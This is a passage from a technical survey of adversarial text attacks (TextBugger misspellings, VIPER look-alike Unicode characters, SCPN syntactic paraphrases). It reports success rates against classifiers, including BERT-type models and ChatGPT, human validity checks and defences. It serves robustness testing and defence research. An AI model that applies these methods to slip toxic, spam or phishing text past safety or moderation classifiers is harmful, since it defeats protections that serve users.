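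Choosing which words to change mattered a great deal. When the researchers altered a random 10% of the words, at most 2.7% of the attacks on their own classifiers succeeded. Two other gradient methods, which shift the word vectors and then look up the nearest real words, succeeded on 24% to 41% of the texts. TextBugger also beat DeepWordBug, an earlier misspelling attack, on every online target. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words, picked its edits at random, and succeeded 68.1% of the time on Amazon's service.

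As with PWWS, an attacker who can't see the classifier's scores can reuse texts that fooled another model. Between 14% and 40% of the film reviews that Li and colleagues altered to fool one of their own classifiers also fooled a different classifier or service.

### What readers noticed

Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to crowd workers and collected three labels for each. The texts were film reviews and online comments, and all the altered ones had fooled a classifier. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Most mistakes in both groups came from a few ambiguous texts.

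The workers also marked anything that looked wrong. They found 30% of the bugs, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and near words the hardest. They often noticed a zero in place of "o" but seldom a "1" in place of "l".

This is strong evidence that a few misspellings do not hide the opinion in a full-length review. As with PWWS, the evidence is weaker for SST-2, where two bugs would affect 12% of the words in a typical sentence.

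### Spelling correction and adversarial training

Li and colleagues tested the obvious defence, a spell-checker, by passing the altered texts through Microsoft's context-aware spelling service before classification. On IMDB, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's classification service and from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's. Across five targets, the attack still succeeded on 21% to 32% of IMDB reviews and 29% to 38% of MR snippets. The spell-checker undid fewer than 10% of the near-word substitutions, because the substitutes are correctly spelt.

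The attack in this test did not account for the spell-checker. An attacker who queried the classifier and the spell-checker together could see which bugs survived correction and choose those, and would therefore probably succeed more often than the attack did after correction in this test. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could respond to spell-checking by using more near words.

Their other defence was adversarial training, which adds altered texts with the correct labels to the training data. They used 2,000 such texts for each dataset. On the two film-review datasets, the retrained classifiers mislabelled between 12% and 28% of altered texts, while the original attack had succeeded 80% to 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean text fell by at most about four points, and some classifiers improved. The share of the altered texts that a retrained classifier mislabels is easier to keep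 low than the success rate of a fresh attack on it, so a tester who uses adversarial training should run TextBugger again on the retrained classifier.

### How much of the text changes

TextBugger requires the whole text to stay similar to the original but doesn't limit how many words it may alter. Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, argue that this inflates its success rates. They ran TextBugger on recurrent classifiers for emails, tweets, online comments and Yelp reviews, and compared it with their own attack, which limits spelling and grammatical errors.

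They write that the attack altered more than 59% of words on average, but their tables show between 21% and 47%, with an average of about 30%. That is still several times what Li and colleagues reported. TextBugger was most successful on tweets, where about a quarter of the words in the altered texts were misspelled. It also altered 98% of the links in the tweets, and a spammer gains nothing from fooling a filter if the link no longer works.

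The average similarity in these tests was 59% to 67%, well below the 80% that the original paper requires. Sabir and colleagues must have run TextBugger with a looser limit or none, and most of the texts they criticise would have counted as failures under the original rules. Their criticism is fair for TextBugger without its similarity check. Broken links matter less for film reviews, but the same problem could affect names and numbers in an NLI test. A report of a TextBugger test should give the similarity threshold and the share of words altered along with the success rate.

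### How the toolkit versions differ

Most testers run TextBugger from a toolkit, and the toolkits changed several details. TextAttack has only the score version, which skips the sentence step and ranks words by how much deleting each one from the whole text changes the score. It leaves very common words alone and sets no length limits, so it can put a space in the middle of a long word. It tries look-alike characters but not neighbouring keys, which TextAttack offers as a separate edit.

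The near words also come from a different source, TextAttack's counter-fitted vectors, although a comment in the code mentions GloVe. Researchers adjusted these vectors to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart, which deals with the "worst" and "better" problem more directly than GloVe does. Readers of TextAttack's summary table could miss this edit, because the entry for TextBugger lists only the four misspellings.

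TextAttack uses the same similarity threshold as the paper, 0.8, but applies it differently. It removes any edit that would break the limit and continues with the others, while the published algorithm ends the attack. TextAttack can therefore succeed on texts where the original would have failed.

OpenAttack's *Attackers API* offers both versions and uses the score version unless the user asks for gradients. Its documentation lists no similarity threshold for TextBugger, so a tester should separately measure how similar the output is to the original text.

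### TextBugger against BERT and its relatives

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran a large test that included both toolkit versions. They fine-tuned BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six datasets and attacked texts that the models had labelled correctly, with at most 500 queries per text. They used the score version from TextAttack and the OpenAttack version, which they list as the gradient version. The rates below for the three sentiment datasets are averages over the three models. The last two columns show how often crowd workers gave the original label to texts sampled from the successful attacks.

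| Dataset | Success, TextAttack | Success, OpenAttack | Label kept, TextAttack | Label kept, OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68% | 65% | 67% | 50% |
| IMDB | 57% | 79% | 56% | 46% |
| Tweets on climate change | 74% | 81% | 54% | 57% |

The models had a clean accuracy of about 92% on SST-2, so a 68% success rate would reduce it to roughly 30%. Pretraining and subword tokenizers evidently do not stop the attack, but they may weaken it. Li and colleagues had higher success rates, 80% to 93%, on MR with their own older classifiers, though the attack versions and datasets differed.

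The three-point gap between the toolkits on SST-2 means little, because Asthana and colleagues attacked far more texts with OpenAttack's version than with TextAttack's. The gap on IMDB is larger, and the query limit may explain part of it, because the reviews average 231 words and TextAttack's version can use up to one query per word before it makes any edit.

DeepWordBug had a success rate of 79% on SST-2, higher than both versions of TextBugger. In the original paper, TextBugger always did better. In this test, DeepWordBug only has to keep the number of changed characters low, while TextBugger has to pass a similarity check.

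In one example from Asthana and colleagues, TextBugger combines two kinds of edit. A reviewer felt "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole", and XLNet labelled the sentence negative with 89% confidence. TextBugger changed "neither" to "nor" earlier in the sentence and replaced the first letter of "dissatisfied" with an odd character. XLNet then labelled the sentence positive with 53% confidence, although a reader can still recognise the word and the opinion.

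Other edits change the meaning or grammar of the text. In an abusive comment, TextAttack's version deleted a letter from "moron" and produced "moon", a real word with a different meaning. OpenAttack's version replaced "like", a preposition in that comment, with "loves".

The workers' labels in this test are much less favourable to TextBugger than the 94.9% in the original study, but the two results are not directly comparable. Asthana and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and counted a positive or negative label as lost if the median rating was exactly 3. They also report no ratings for unaltered texts, so some of the losses may come from sentences that were unclear to begin with. The samples were also small, at most 90 texts for each attack on SST-2.

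### Misspelt hypotheses

Li and colleagues and Asthana and colleagues tested sentiment and abusive language but not NLI, so their success rates may not carry over to it. In a hypothesis, a misspelling should be less likely than a synonym to change the correct label, because a reader who recognises the intended word will judge the same statement. The exceptions are misspellings that form another word. For example, if TextBugger deletes the "r" from "horse" in "A person is outdoors, on a horse", the sentence says the person is on a hose. Most readers who see the premise would probably guess the intended word, but the new hypothesis, taken literally, no longer follows from the premise.

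The near-word edit is riskier because it can change the correct label, as the named-entity rule in PWWS can. GloVe can place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and such words are often different members of one category, such as two colours or two numbers. A tester can run TextBugger on SNLI with and without the near-word edit and report both rates.

For sentence pairs, the sentence ranking makes no sense on the hypothesis alone, because the classifier needs the premise to classify it. TextAttack's version avoids this problem by omitting the ranking, but it still allows edits to the premise. If the similarity score covers both sentences, a long unaltered premise will keep it high even when the hypothesis has changed a lot, so the tester should calculate it on the hypothesis alone.

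## VIPER: replacing letters with characters that look alike

VIPER, short for "visual perturber", goes through a text one character at a time and decides at random whether to replace each one with a character that looks similar, such as "ê" for "e". Unlike TextBugger, it does not select which words to change. It also does not use the classifier, so an attacker can prepare the texts before knowing which model will process them. The attack works because people recognize characters by shape, while a language model receives them as codes. A reader sees "ê" as almost an "e", but nothing in its code marks it as a kind of "e".

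### The procedure and the three character spaces

Eger and colleagues write the attack as VIPER(*p*, CES), where CES is a "character embedding space" that the attack uses only to find a letter's look-alikes. The program replaces each character independently with probability *p*, drawing the replacement from up to 20 nearest neighbours in the space. All the candidates come from the first 30,000 characters of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts.

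| Space | How it finds neighbours | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ICES (image-based) | Compares pictures of the characters | "Λ" for "A", "1" for "i" |
| DCES (description-based) | Matches the characters' official names | "à" for "a", "и" for "i" |
| ECES ("easy") | Uses one hand-picked accented form per letter | "ĉ" for "c" |

For ICES, the program draws each character as a greyscale image of 24 by 24 pixels and stacks the rows into a vector of 576 numbers between 0 and 255. Characters with similar vectors are neighbours. Replacing a character with a neighbour can turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b". The method also applies to digits and punctuation.

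DCES finds a character's neighbours by matching the letter and case in its Unicode name. For example, "a" is LATIN SMALL LETTER A and "à" is LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE, so they are neighbours. Characters matched this way can still look different. The Cyrillic small letter i, "и", counts as a neighbour of "i" but looks like a mirrored "n". ICES and DCES share only four or five of a character's 20 neighbours.

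ECES has one substitute for each of the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters, always with a mark above or below. Eger and colleagues used DCES and ECES for their attacks and reserved ICES for their defences, because a defence built on the same space as the attack would seem more effective than it is.

Oddly, the paper makes the chance of drawing a neighbour proportional to its distance from the original letter. Taken literally, this favours the least similar of the 20 neighbours. DCES is unaffected because it treats all neighbours as equally distant.

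### How many letters change

In a text of *n* letters, VIPER replaces *np* on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Take an invented review with 60 letters: "A warm and funny film with two splendid actors and a clever closing scene". At p = 0.1, VIPER replaces six letters on average, and usually between four and eight. At p = 0.4 it replaces 24 on average, and usually between 20 and 28. With ECES, one result at p = 0.1 might be:

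"A warm and fŭnny film with two spļendîd actôrs and a clever clôsing ŝcene"

The number of damaged words affects a classifier more than the number of replaced letters, because one strange character is enough to make a subword tokenizer split a word differently. VIPER leaves a word of *k* letters intact with probability (1 − p)^k. For "splendid", that is 43% at p = 0.1 and 2% at p = 0.4. In the whole 14-word review, VIPER damages about five words at p = 0.1 and 11 or 12 at p = 0.4.

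Since the attack is blind, many of these edits are wasted. An accent on "with" or "two" should have little effect on a sentiment classifier, while one on "splendid" might have more. When Eger and colleagues examined their attacks on toxic comments, they found that altering a pronoun had little effect, but 55% of the successful attacks had altered at least one of 20 hand-picked offensive words. They decided against a version that focuses on important words, because those words differ from task to task and the attack would then require knowledge of the target.

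Some real attackers also seem to replace letters more or less at random. *BitAbuse* (2025), which collects phishing messages with look-alike characters, reports that a letter may appear both altered and unaltered within the same word.

### What readers can still read

Eger and colleagues gave altered sentences to six annotators, all university employees or students with native or near-native English, and asked them to write out the originals. Each setting had 60 to 120 sentences. The researchers then counted the edits needed to turn each answer into the original sentence and divided that count by the length of the longer of the two.

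Even when VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, the annotators recovered at least 93% of them on average, whichever character space it used. The accents added by ECES made little difference. The annotators copied 75% of the ECES sentences without a mistake, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. DCES was harder than ECES, and ICES was hardest, probably because it can swap one letter for another and also changes numbers.

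These results come from people who were asked to repair damaged text, and someone skimming reviews may give up sooner. An error rate of 7% means about four wrong characters in a 60-letter review, and all four could fall in the word that carries the opinion. As with misspellings, the label stays correct if the reader recovers the original words. However, ICES is unsuitable for testing NLI models because it could turn "hat" into "bat" or change a number.

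The value of *p* is a poor guide to readability. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers pairs of altered words without the originals and asked which, if either, was easier to read. The number of replaced letters and how far the replacements were from the originals did not reliably predict which words stayed readable. A simple model using only those two measures agreed with the researchers' own judgement of legibility 56.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

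Seth and colleagues also found that their readable alterations hurt a toxic-comment classifier more than VIPER's did. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, recovered fewer of the original words from their alterations than from VIPER's. A classifier that withstands VIPER may therefore still fail on other look-alikes that people can read.

### Losses in the original tests

The original tests covered four tasks, none of them sentiment analysis or NLI:

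| Task | Unit that gets a label | Loss relative to the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting pronunciation | Letter | 40% at p = 0.1 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Word | More than 40% at p = 0.4 |
| Chunking (grouping words into phrases) | Word | Steeper than tagging, and as much as 82% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Whole comment | 30%, and only at p = 0.9 |

Toxic-comment detection is the task closest to sentiment analysis, so the last row seems reassuring. Some of the difference arises because a tagger has to label every word and probably mislabels any that VIPER makes unrecognisable, while a toxic comment may contain several clues and the detector needs only one.

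But part of the difference comes from the measure. Toxic comment classification is scored by the area under the ranking curve, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. If the clean score was close to 1, the classifier could lose at most about half of it, so a 30% loss would be well over half of the possible damage. Tagging accuracy can fall much further. Eger and colleagues warn that the lowest possible score differs between tasks.

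DCES and ECES produced almost identical losses, although readers found ECES text much easier to read. A tester therefore gains nothing from using DCES on an undefended classifier and can use ECES, which leaves less doubt about the label.

The classifiers failed because their character vectors contained almost no information about shape. Eger and colleagues had extended the language model ELMo from 256 characters to 30,000 and trained it on a billion words. In the vectors it learned, the nearest neighbours of "e" were mostly unrelated characters, many of them Chinese. They also compared the vector for a clean sentence with the vectors for its altered version and for a random other sentence. With DCES at p = 0.1, the altered version was closer to the clean sentence than the random one was 98% of the time. At p = 0.4, it was closer only 38% of the time.

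### Four defences

The simplest defence is adversarial training. Eger and colleagues replaced the clean training texts with versions altered using ICES at p = 0.2, then attacked the trained classifiers with DCES. At p = 0.5, this recovered 17 percentage points of the clean score in chunking and 12 in part-of-speech tagging. Training on random character replacements also helped, but less, so the classifiers learned something about look-alikes as well as damaged text in general.

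The second defence replaced the learned character vectors with the 576-number image vectors, so that "e" and "ê" start out similar. On its own, this helped a lot with pronunciation but made tagging and chunking slightly worse. Combining it with adversarial training recovered 20 points in tagging at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 the chunking score stayed below 60% of its clean value.

The fourth defence leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces every unusual character in the text with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark that looks most like it. It almost completely undid ECES, but slightly reduced performance on unattacked texts that contained genuine foreign characters. The combined defence worked better against DCES on every task except toxic comments.

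Text can also be cleaned by replacing each unusual character with the letter mentioned in its Unicode name. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested VIPER on five systems for detecting offensive tweets, two of them based on BERT. The attack lowered accuracy by 37 points on average. With this cleaning, the average loss was 7 points.

Even that figure probably understates how well the defence works. For ECES, the remaining loss was 4 points on average at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.4, and one of the BERT systems did better than on the original tweets. If the cleaning restores every letter, *p* makes no difference, and the remaining loss is a side effect of the cleaning. The cleaning only partly stopped DCES, which still caused a loss of 13 points at p = 0.4.

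### Look-alikes and inference

The first test on NLI with a transformer came a year after VIPER. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, collected ten kinds of character-level attack, including one derived from VIPER, and ran them on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. To find look-alikes, they trained a neural network on pictures of about 65,000 characters and chose each letter's replacement from its 20 nearest neighbours.

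Their *p* does not mean the same as VIPER's. The program first picks a share *p* of the words and then replaces each letter in those words with probability *p*, so it changes about p² of all letters. The three settings, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, correspond to roughly 4%, 25% and 64% of letters. RoBERTa had a clean accuracy of 90.4% on SNLI, and these are its accuracies under some of the attacks:

| Attack on SNLI | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
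|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 53.1% | 35.3% | 34.4% |
| Letters of a word in random order | 70.4% | 45.7% | 38.4% |
| Punctuation or spaces inside words | 76.0% | 52.3% | 34.7% |
| Neighbouring keys | 76.9% | 60.2% | 44.2% |
| Last letter missing | 79.8% | 72.9% | 72.0% |

At p = 0.5, the look-alike characters had already reduced RoBERTa's accuracy almost to chance. The results at the three settings convert to attack success rates of 41%, 61% and 62%. The last two are slightly too low because the attack also corrects some of the classifier's errors by accident.

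The most informative comparison is with the attack that substitutes neighbouring keys, which also picks words and then letters with the same probabilities and so should change a similar share of the text. At p = 0.2, RoBERTa lost only 13 points to that attack but 37 to the look-alikes, so foreign characters evidently do more harm than ordinary typing errors. Eger and Benz attribute this to characters outside the model's vocabulary and to the extra tokens they create, which could push the end of a text past the model's length limit. The first reason may not apply to RoBERTa, whose tokenizer can represent any character as bytes, and the second is unlikely for SNLI's short sentences. More probably, the rare characters split familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. A loss of 37 points from changing four letters in a hundred is still surprisingly large, and the program may have changed more of the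 text than the description implies.

On toxic comments, RoBERTa's score also fell faster than the 2019 classifier's. It dropped from 0.93 to 0.64 at p = 0.5, a relative loss of 31% with about a quarter of the letters changed. The 2019 classifier lost that much only when 90% of the letters were changed, though that test used different look-alikes.

Eger and Benz then trained RoBERTa on all the other attacks and tested it on look-alikes, to simulate an attack the defender had not seen. Accuracy on SNLI rose to 70.8%, 48.8% and 40.2% at the three settings, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Training only on the attack that inserts punctuation gave similar accuracies of 72.3%, 51.0% and 39.1%. Neither defence helped much once most letters had changed.

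Another approach is to give the model images of text instead of tokens. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, a language model that works this way. When characters in SNLI were replaced with look-alikes from Unicode's list of confusable characters, PIXEL lost accuracy, but less than BERT did. Both models had been fine-tuned on altered text, and without this PIXEL sometimes did poorly on text that looked different from its training data. It was also less accurate than BERT on clean text, scoring 89.6% on SST-2 against BERT's 92.6%.

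### Later tests on sentiment

Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, tested look-alike characters on SST-2. They trained two small models from scratch on the same text, one using ordinary token vectors as input and the other using a picture of each token, and added a classifier on top of each. As they replaced more characters, accuracy fell by 0.6 for the token model and 0.3 for the picture model.

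Neither number is a good estimate for a fine-tuned BERT or GPT-2. Random edits should leave a classifier with two balanced labels right about half the time, so they shouldn't be able to cause a fall of 0.6. A fall that large suggests a problem with the set-up or the measure. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the tokenizer would split the altered text exactly as it split the original. This favours the picture model, because a look-alike character often changes where the splits fall.

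*MIXAR* (2026) tested the original GPT-2, though on other tasks. It compared GPT-2 and one other model that uses a tokenizer to models that read pixels, on predicting the last word of a passage and answering simple questions. With a tenth of the letters replaced, the tokenizer models kept 26% to 56% of their clean accuracy, and the pixel models kept 54% to 83%.

Chatbots seem to handle look-alikes better in sentiment analysis. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) replaced every letter in the words most important to the sentiment with look-alikes. This reduced ChatGPT's performance more than typing errors did, but less than synonyms did. Unlike VIPER, the attack targeted specific words, so an untargeted version would probably have done less damage.

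The most detailed recent figures come from Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, who attacked a classifier built on ModernBERT, a modern successor to BERT. Their 566 short texts were synthetic and covered sentiment and several other tasks. These are the success rates for six of the edits:

| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8% |
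| Accents added to letters | 12.4% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Full-width forms of the letters | 71% |
| An invisible character after every letter | 72% |

The losses closely followed the number of extra tokens each edit created, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This fits the idea that the damage comes from how the tokenizer splits the text. It also explains why an invisible character, which VIPER never uses, can do as much harm as a visible one. The light edits did much less damage here than in Eger and Benz's SNLI test, but the tasks and models differ, and common Cyrillic letters may be easier for a model than the rarer characters their method could pick.

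Khan and P also tested how well defences work against tricks their designers had not planned for. Twelve Unicode tricks, including accents and Greek look-alikes, made the classifier get wrong an average of 34.9% of the texts it had previously classified correctly. A cleaning program that standardised Unicode characters and removed accents and invisible characters cut this loss to 1.5%, but it was written with the list of attacks in mind. A program written only for Cyrillic look-alikes and one kind of invisible character still left the loss at 23.7%. Fine-tuning on altered text did even less, lowering the loss by under four percentage points.

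## SCPN: rewriting the sentence in another grammatical form

SCPN, short for "syntactically controlled paraphrase network", rewrites the whole sentence to fit a grammatical pattern, for example by moving a phrase from the end to the front. PWWS, TextBugger and VIPER change words or letters but keep the sentence's structure. Like VIPER, SCPN produces its texts without using the classifier. However, it needs its own neural network, and the quality of its paraphrases depends on how well that network has learned to change the grammar while keeping the meaning.

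### Learning to paraphrase from translations

Training the network takes a very large number of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different wording. Iyyer and colleagues used ParaNMT-50M, a dataset of over 50 million pairs. Its makers took English sentences that had Czech translations, used a translation program to turn the Czech back into English, and paired each result with the original sentence.

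Iyyer and colleagues then ran a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical tree, on both sentences of every pair. For "She drove home." the tree, without the words, is

(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. The first noun phrase is a pronoun (PRP), and the verb phrase contains a past-tense verb (VBD) and a noun (NN).

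In training, the network receives the first sentence and the tree of the second, and learns to produce the second sentence. The researchers also used each pair in the opposite direction, so that the network would not just learn to imitate the translation program's output.

The network is an encoder-decoder. The encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, turns the input sentence into a series of vectors, and the decoder, another LSTM, writes the paraphrase one word piece at a time. At step *t* the decoder computes

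h_t = LSTM([w_(t−1); a_t; z_t])

Here w_(t−1) is the vector of the previous word piece, a_t is a weighted average of the encoder's vectors for the input sentence, and z_t is a similar average over the target tree. The weights change at every step, so the decoder can give more weight to the part of the tree it is writing. The decoder can also copy words from the input. When Iyyer and colleagues removed z_t, 38.6% of the outputs had the same top-level structure as the input, so the tree does a lot to make the network change the grammar.

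### From a template to a sentence

At test time the paraphrase does not exist yet, so someone has to supply its parse tree, which can run to hundreds of symbols. SCPN therefore requires only a parse template, the top two levels of the tree. The template of "She drove home." specifies a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, but not what those phrases contain.

Giving the template directly to the paraphraser worked badly. It often wrote short, formulaic sentences that lost the meaning of the input. Iyyer and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to fill in the missing levels, so SCPN now works in two steps:

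1. The parse generator receives the tree of the input sentence and the template, and writes a full tree.
2. The paraphraser receives the input sentence and that full tree, and writes the new sentence.

One sentence from the Stanford treebank reads "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer". The template (S(PP)(,)(NP)(VP)) calls for a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The parse generator fills in the structure of each phrase, such as a preposition followed by an "-ing" verb in the prepositional phrase. The paraphraser then writes "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Apart from one article, only the word order has changed. The classifier labelled the original correctly but got the paraphrase wrong.

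For SCPN, Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in the training data instead of looking for the one that best suits each sentence. They then removed bad paraphrases with two filters. A paraphrase must have an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5 with the original, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the similarity between the two sentences' vectors must be at least 0.7.

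In the first step, 99.9% of the generated trees matched their template, but in the second only 51.6% of the finished sentences matched. Many of the others differed by a single phrase, which matters little for an attack as long as the grammar has changed.

A more serious problem is that some outputs are not paraphrases. Before any classifier was involved, crowd workers rated 100 filtered pairs and found that 62% were grammatical paraphrases, 19% were ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% differed in meaning from the original. Plain back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back without controlling the grammar, scored about the same (65%, 17% and 18%), so asking for a particular structure did not make the paraphrases noticeably worse.

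### How the paraphrases fail

Some templates do not suit the sentence. Iyyer and colleagues print several versions of "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes":

| Requested form | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clause first, then the main statement | "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief" | Close to the original |
| Question | "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" | Different meaning |
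| Noun phrases with no clause | "look at the time the thief comes." | Different meaning |

Other templates have no room for part of the sentence, so SCPN leaves that part out. One favourable review calls a film "moody, heartbreaking" and praises a natural style that makes the characters convincing "even when its script is not". SCPN's version begins "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which drops both adjectives and changes the subject from the film to a man. It also drops "even", so the characters now seem convincing when the script is not, and little of the praise remains. Iyyer and colleagues count this among their adversarial examples, but a classifier's error on it is partly excusable because the meaning has changed.

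In another example, a character named Grishanov thinks that Zacharias did not deserve to die, and is aware of the irony of his own situation. The paraphrase omits Grishanov, so the "he" who is aware of the irony now seems to be Zacharias. This would hardly affect a sentiment label, but it could easily change an inference label.

Iyyer and colleagues also warn that SCPN could drop a negation. The filters would probably not catch this. If SCPN dropped only "no" from the sentence about the suffering child, eight of its nine words would remain and both scores would stay high, but the sentence would mean the opposite.

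### Breaking sentiment and entailment classifiers

To test the attack, Iyyer and colleagues drew ten of the twenty templates at random and used them to paraphrase held-out sentences from the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and the entailment dataset SICK. On SICK they rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. They attacked bidirectional LSTMs and counted an input as broken if any of its ten paraphrases changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. For comparison, they ran the same test with the ten most probable outputs of back-translation.

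They also gave crowd workers 100 of the successful paraphrases from each condition and asked them to choose the correct label. A paraphrase is valid if it keeps the original label. The last column is the product of the two rates.

| Dataset | Method | Inputs broken | Valid | Broken with a valid text (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% |
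| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% |

The estimates assume that the 100 sampled texts are typical and that each broken input depends on a single paraphrase. Some inputs probably had several paraphrases that fooled the classifier, and only one of them has to be valid, so the true rates could be higher. The workers also did not label the original sentences. People disagree about some of those too, so SCPN may not have caused all of the missing 23%.

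The broken rates are shares of all held-out inputs, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. Test accuracy was 83.1% on SST and 82.1% on SICK. If accuracy on the held-out inputs was the same as on the test set, the attack success rates as defined earlier were about 50% on SST and 41% on SICK.

SCPN broke about twice as many SST sentences as back-translation, but some of that advantage may not come from changing the grammar. The ten most probable translations of a sentence tend to be very similar, so back-translation had fewer distinct attempts. Iyyer and colleagues tried to make the translations more varied, but workers then rated 49% of them as not paraphrases at all. The researchers were also struck by how well back-translation did, since it mostly swaps words. In one review it changed "frailty" to "weakness" and "ruthlessness" to "recklessness", and the classifier's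 prediction changed.

Comparing the SICK result with attacks on SNLI takes some care because those attacks usually alter the hypothesis. In the earlier SNLI example, the hypothesis is "A person is outdoors, on a horse". If SCPN drops the horse from the premise, the hypothesis no longer follows and the correct label becomes "neutral", but if it drops the horse from the hypothesis, the hypothesis still follows. Dropping a detail from the hypothesis is more likely to change the correct label when that label is "contradiction", because the missing detail may be the one that conflicted with the premise. A report on SCPN and NLI should therefore specify which sentence the attack rewrote.

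### SCPN against BERT and its relatives

Most later tests of SCPN used pretrained models. The attack can be run from OpenAttack. At the time of the OpenAttack paper, TextAttack had no sentence-level attacks because its framework did not suit them. The following success rates against fine-tuned BERT come from Zeng and colleagues; Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*; and Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*.

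| Texts | Zeng and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Moraffah and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68% | 52.8% | – |
| AG's News | – | 33.0% | 63.4% |
| IMDB reviews | – | – | 38.2% |
| Hate speech | – | 6.6% | – |

On SST-2, these rates are at least as high as the estimated 50% for the LSTM, so pretraining gave no obvious protection. In the test by Qi and colleagues, BERT was slightly less vulnerable than two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, for which SCPN succeeded on 60.0% and 64.7% of inputs. RoBERTa and XLNet were about as vulnerable as BERT on the news items and IMDB reviews that Moraffah and Liu used.

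The rates from different papers do not agree well. SCPN did almost twice as well on AG's News in one test as in another, and the 15-point gap on SST-2 is too large to be sampling error. The query limits, 500 for Zeng and colleagues and 50 for Qi and colleagues, are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because SCPN needs only about 11 queries per input. The set-up must matter in some other way, perhaps through the choice of templates or the use of the filters, so testers should report both.

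The low rate on IMDB is less surprising, because a template describes one sentence and the paraphraser learned from single sentences, while an IMDB review has many. Hate speech was even harder to attack. Qi and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on a few abusive words that are hard to replace in a paraphrase. SCPN mostly reorders words, so an insult is likely to remain in the new sentence, where the classifier can still detect it.

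Many of SCPN's successes against BERT-type models are invalid because the rewritten sentence doesn't keep the original meaning. Qi and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 200 successful SCPN texts from SST-2, and by majority vote only 43% kept the original sentiment. Multiplying this by the 52.8% success rate against BERT gives a valid success rate of roughly 23%. The same calculation for the original LSTM gives about 39%. Zeng and colleagues did not use human judges, but their original and altered texts had an average similarity of 0.56 on the Universal Sentence Encoder. TextBugger requires more than 0.8 on the same measure.

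The fall in validity from 77% to 43% has several possible explanations. The later test may not have used the original filters, its annotators followed different instructions, and its victim was a better classifier. A better classifier misclassifies fewer valid paraphrases, but when SCPN turns praise into criticism, it correctly changes its label and the test records a success. Against a perfect classifier, only invalid texts could count as successes. The share of valid texts among the successes therefore depends on the victim as well as the attack.

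SCPN is also less effective because it doesn't use the classifier's output. Moraffah and Liu built an attack that adjusts its paraphrases according to the classifier's probabilities. Against BERT, it succeeded on 81.2% of news items and 62.2% of IMDB reviews, compared with 63.4% and 38.2% for SCPN. Their attack also uses a newer text generator, so not all of the gain comes from the probabilities. MAYA, an attack from Chen, Su and Wei (2021), *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, allows a fairer comparison. It rewrites phrases as well as whole sentences, and in Moraffah and Liu's test, the version that uses probabilities beat the version that uses only labels by four to five points on the same texts. This suggests that improving the paraphrases matters more than improving the feedback from the classifier.

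Chen and colleagues list SCPN as a decision-based attack, presumably because a tester has to check the classifier's labels to find a paraphrase that works.

Since SCPN does not tailor its texts to a classifier, the same texts can be tried on any number of models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, tested this on ten pairs of classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In each pair, one classifier was a further fine-tuned version of the other. Over 60% of the SCPN texts that fooled the first classifier also fooled the second.

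That figure is hard to interpret. The attacked texts were English film and product reviews, but one pair of classifiers was for Japanese and another was for detecting suicidal posts, and it is unclear which label either pair should give a film review. Qin and colleagues also say that SCPN first finds the phrases that most affect the classifier's output, but the published method does not do this.

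### Training on the paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues also tried SCPN as a defence. They paraphrased the training sentences with the same templates, added the paraphrases to the training data with the original labels, and retrained the LSTMs. The share of broken inputs fell from 41.8% to 31.4% on SST and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed (83.1% to 83.0% on SST, and 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK). Training on back-translations helped on SICK, where the share broken by back-translation fell from 20.4% to 11.2%, but had almost no effect on SST.

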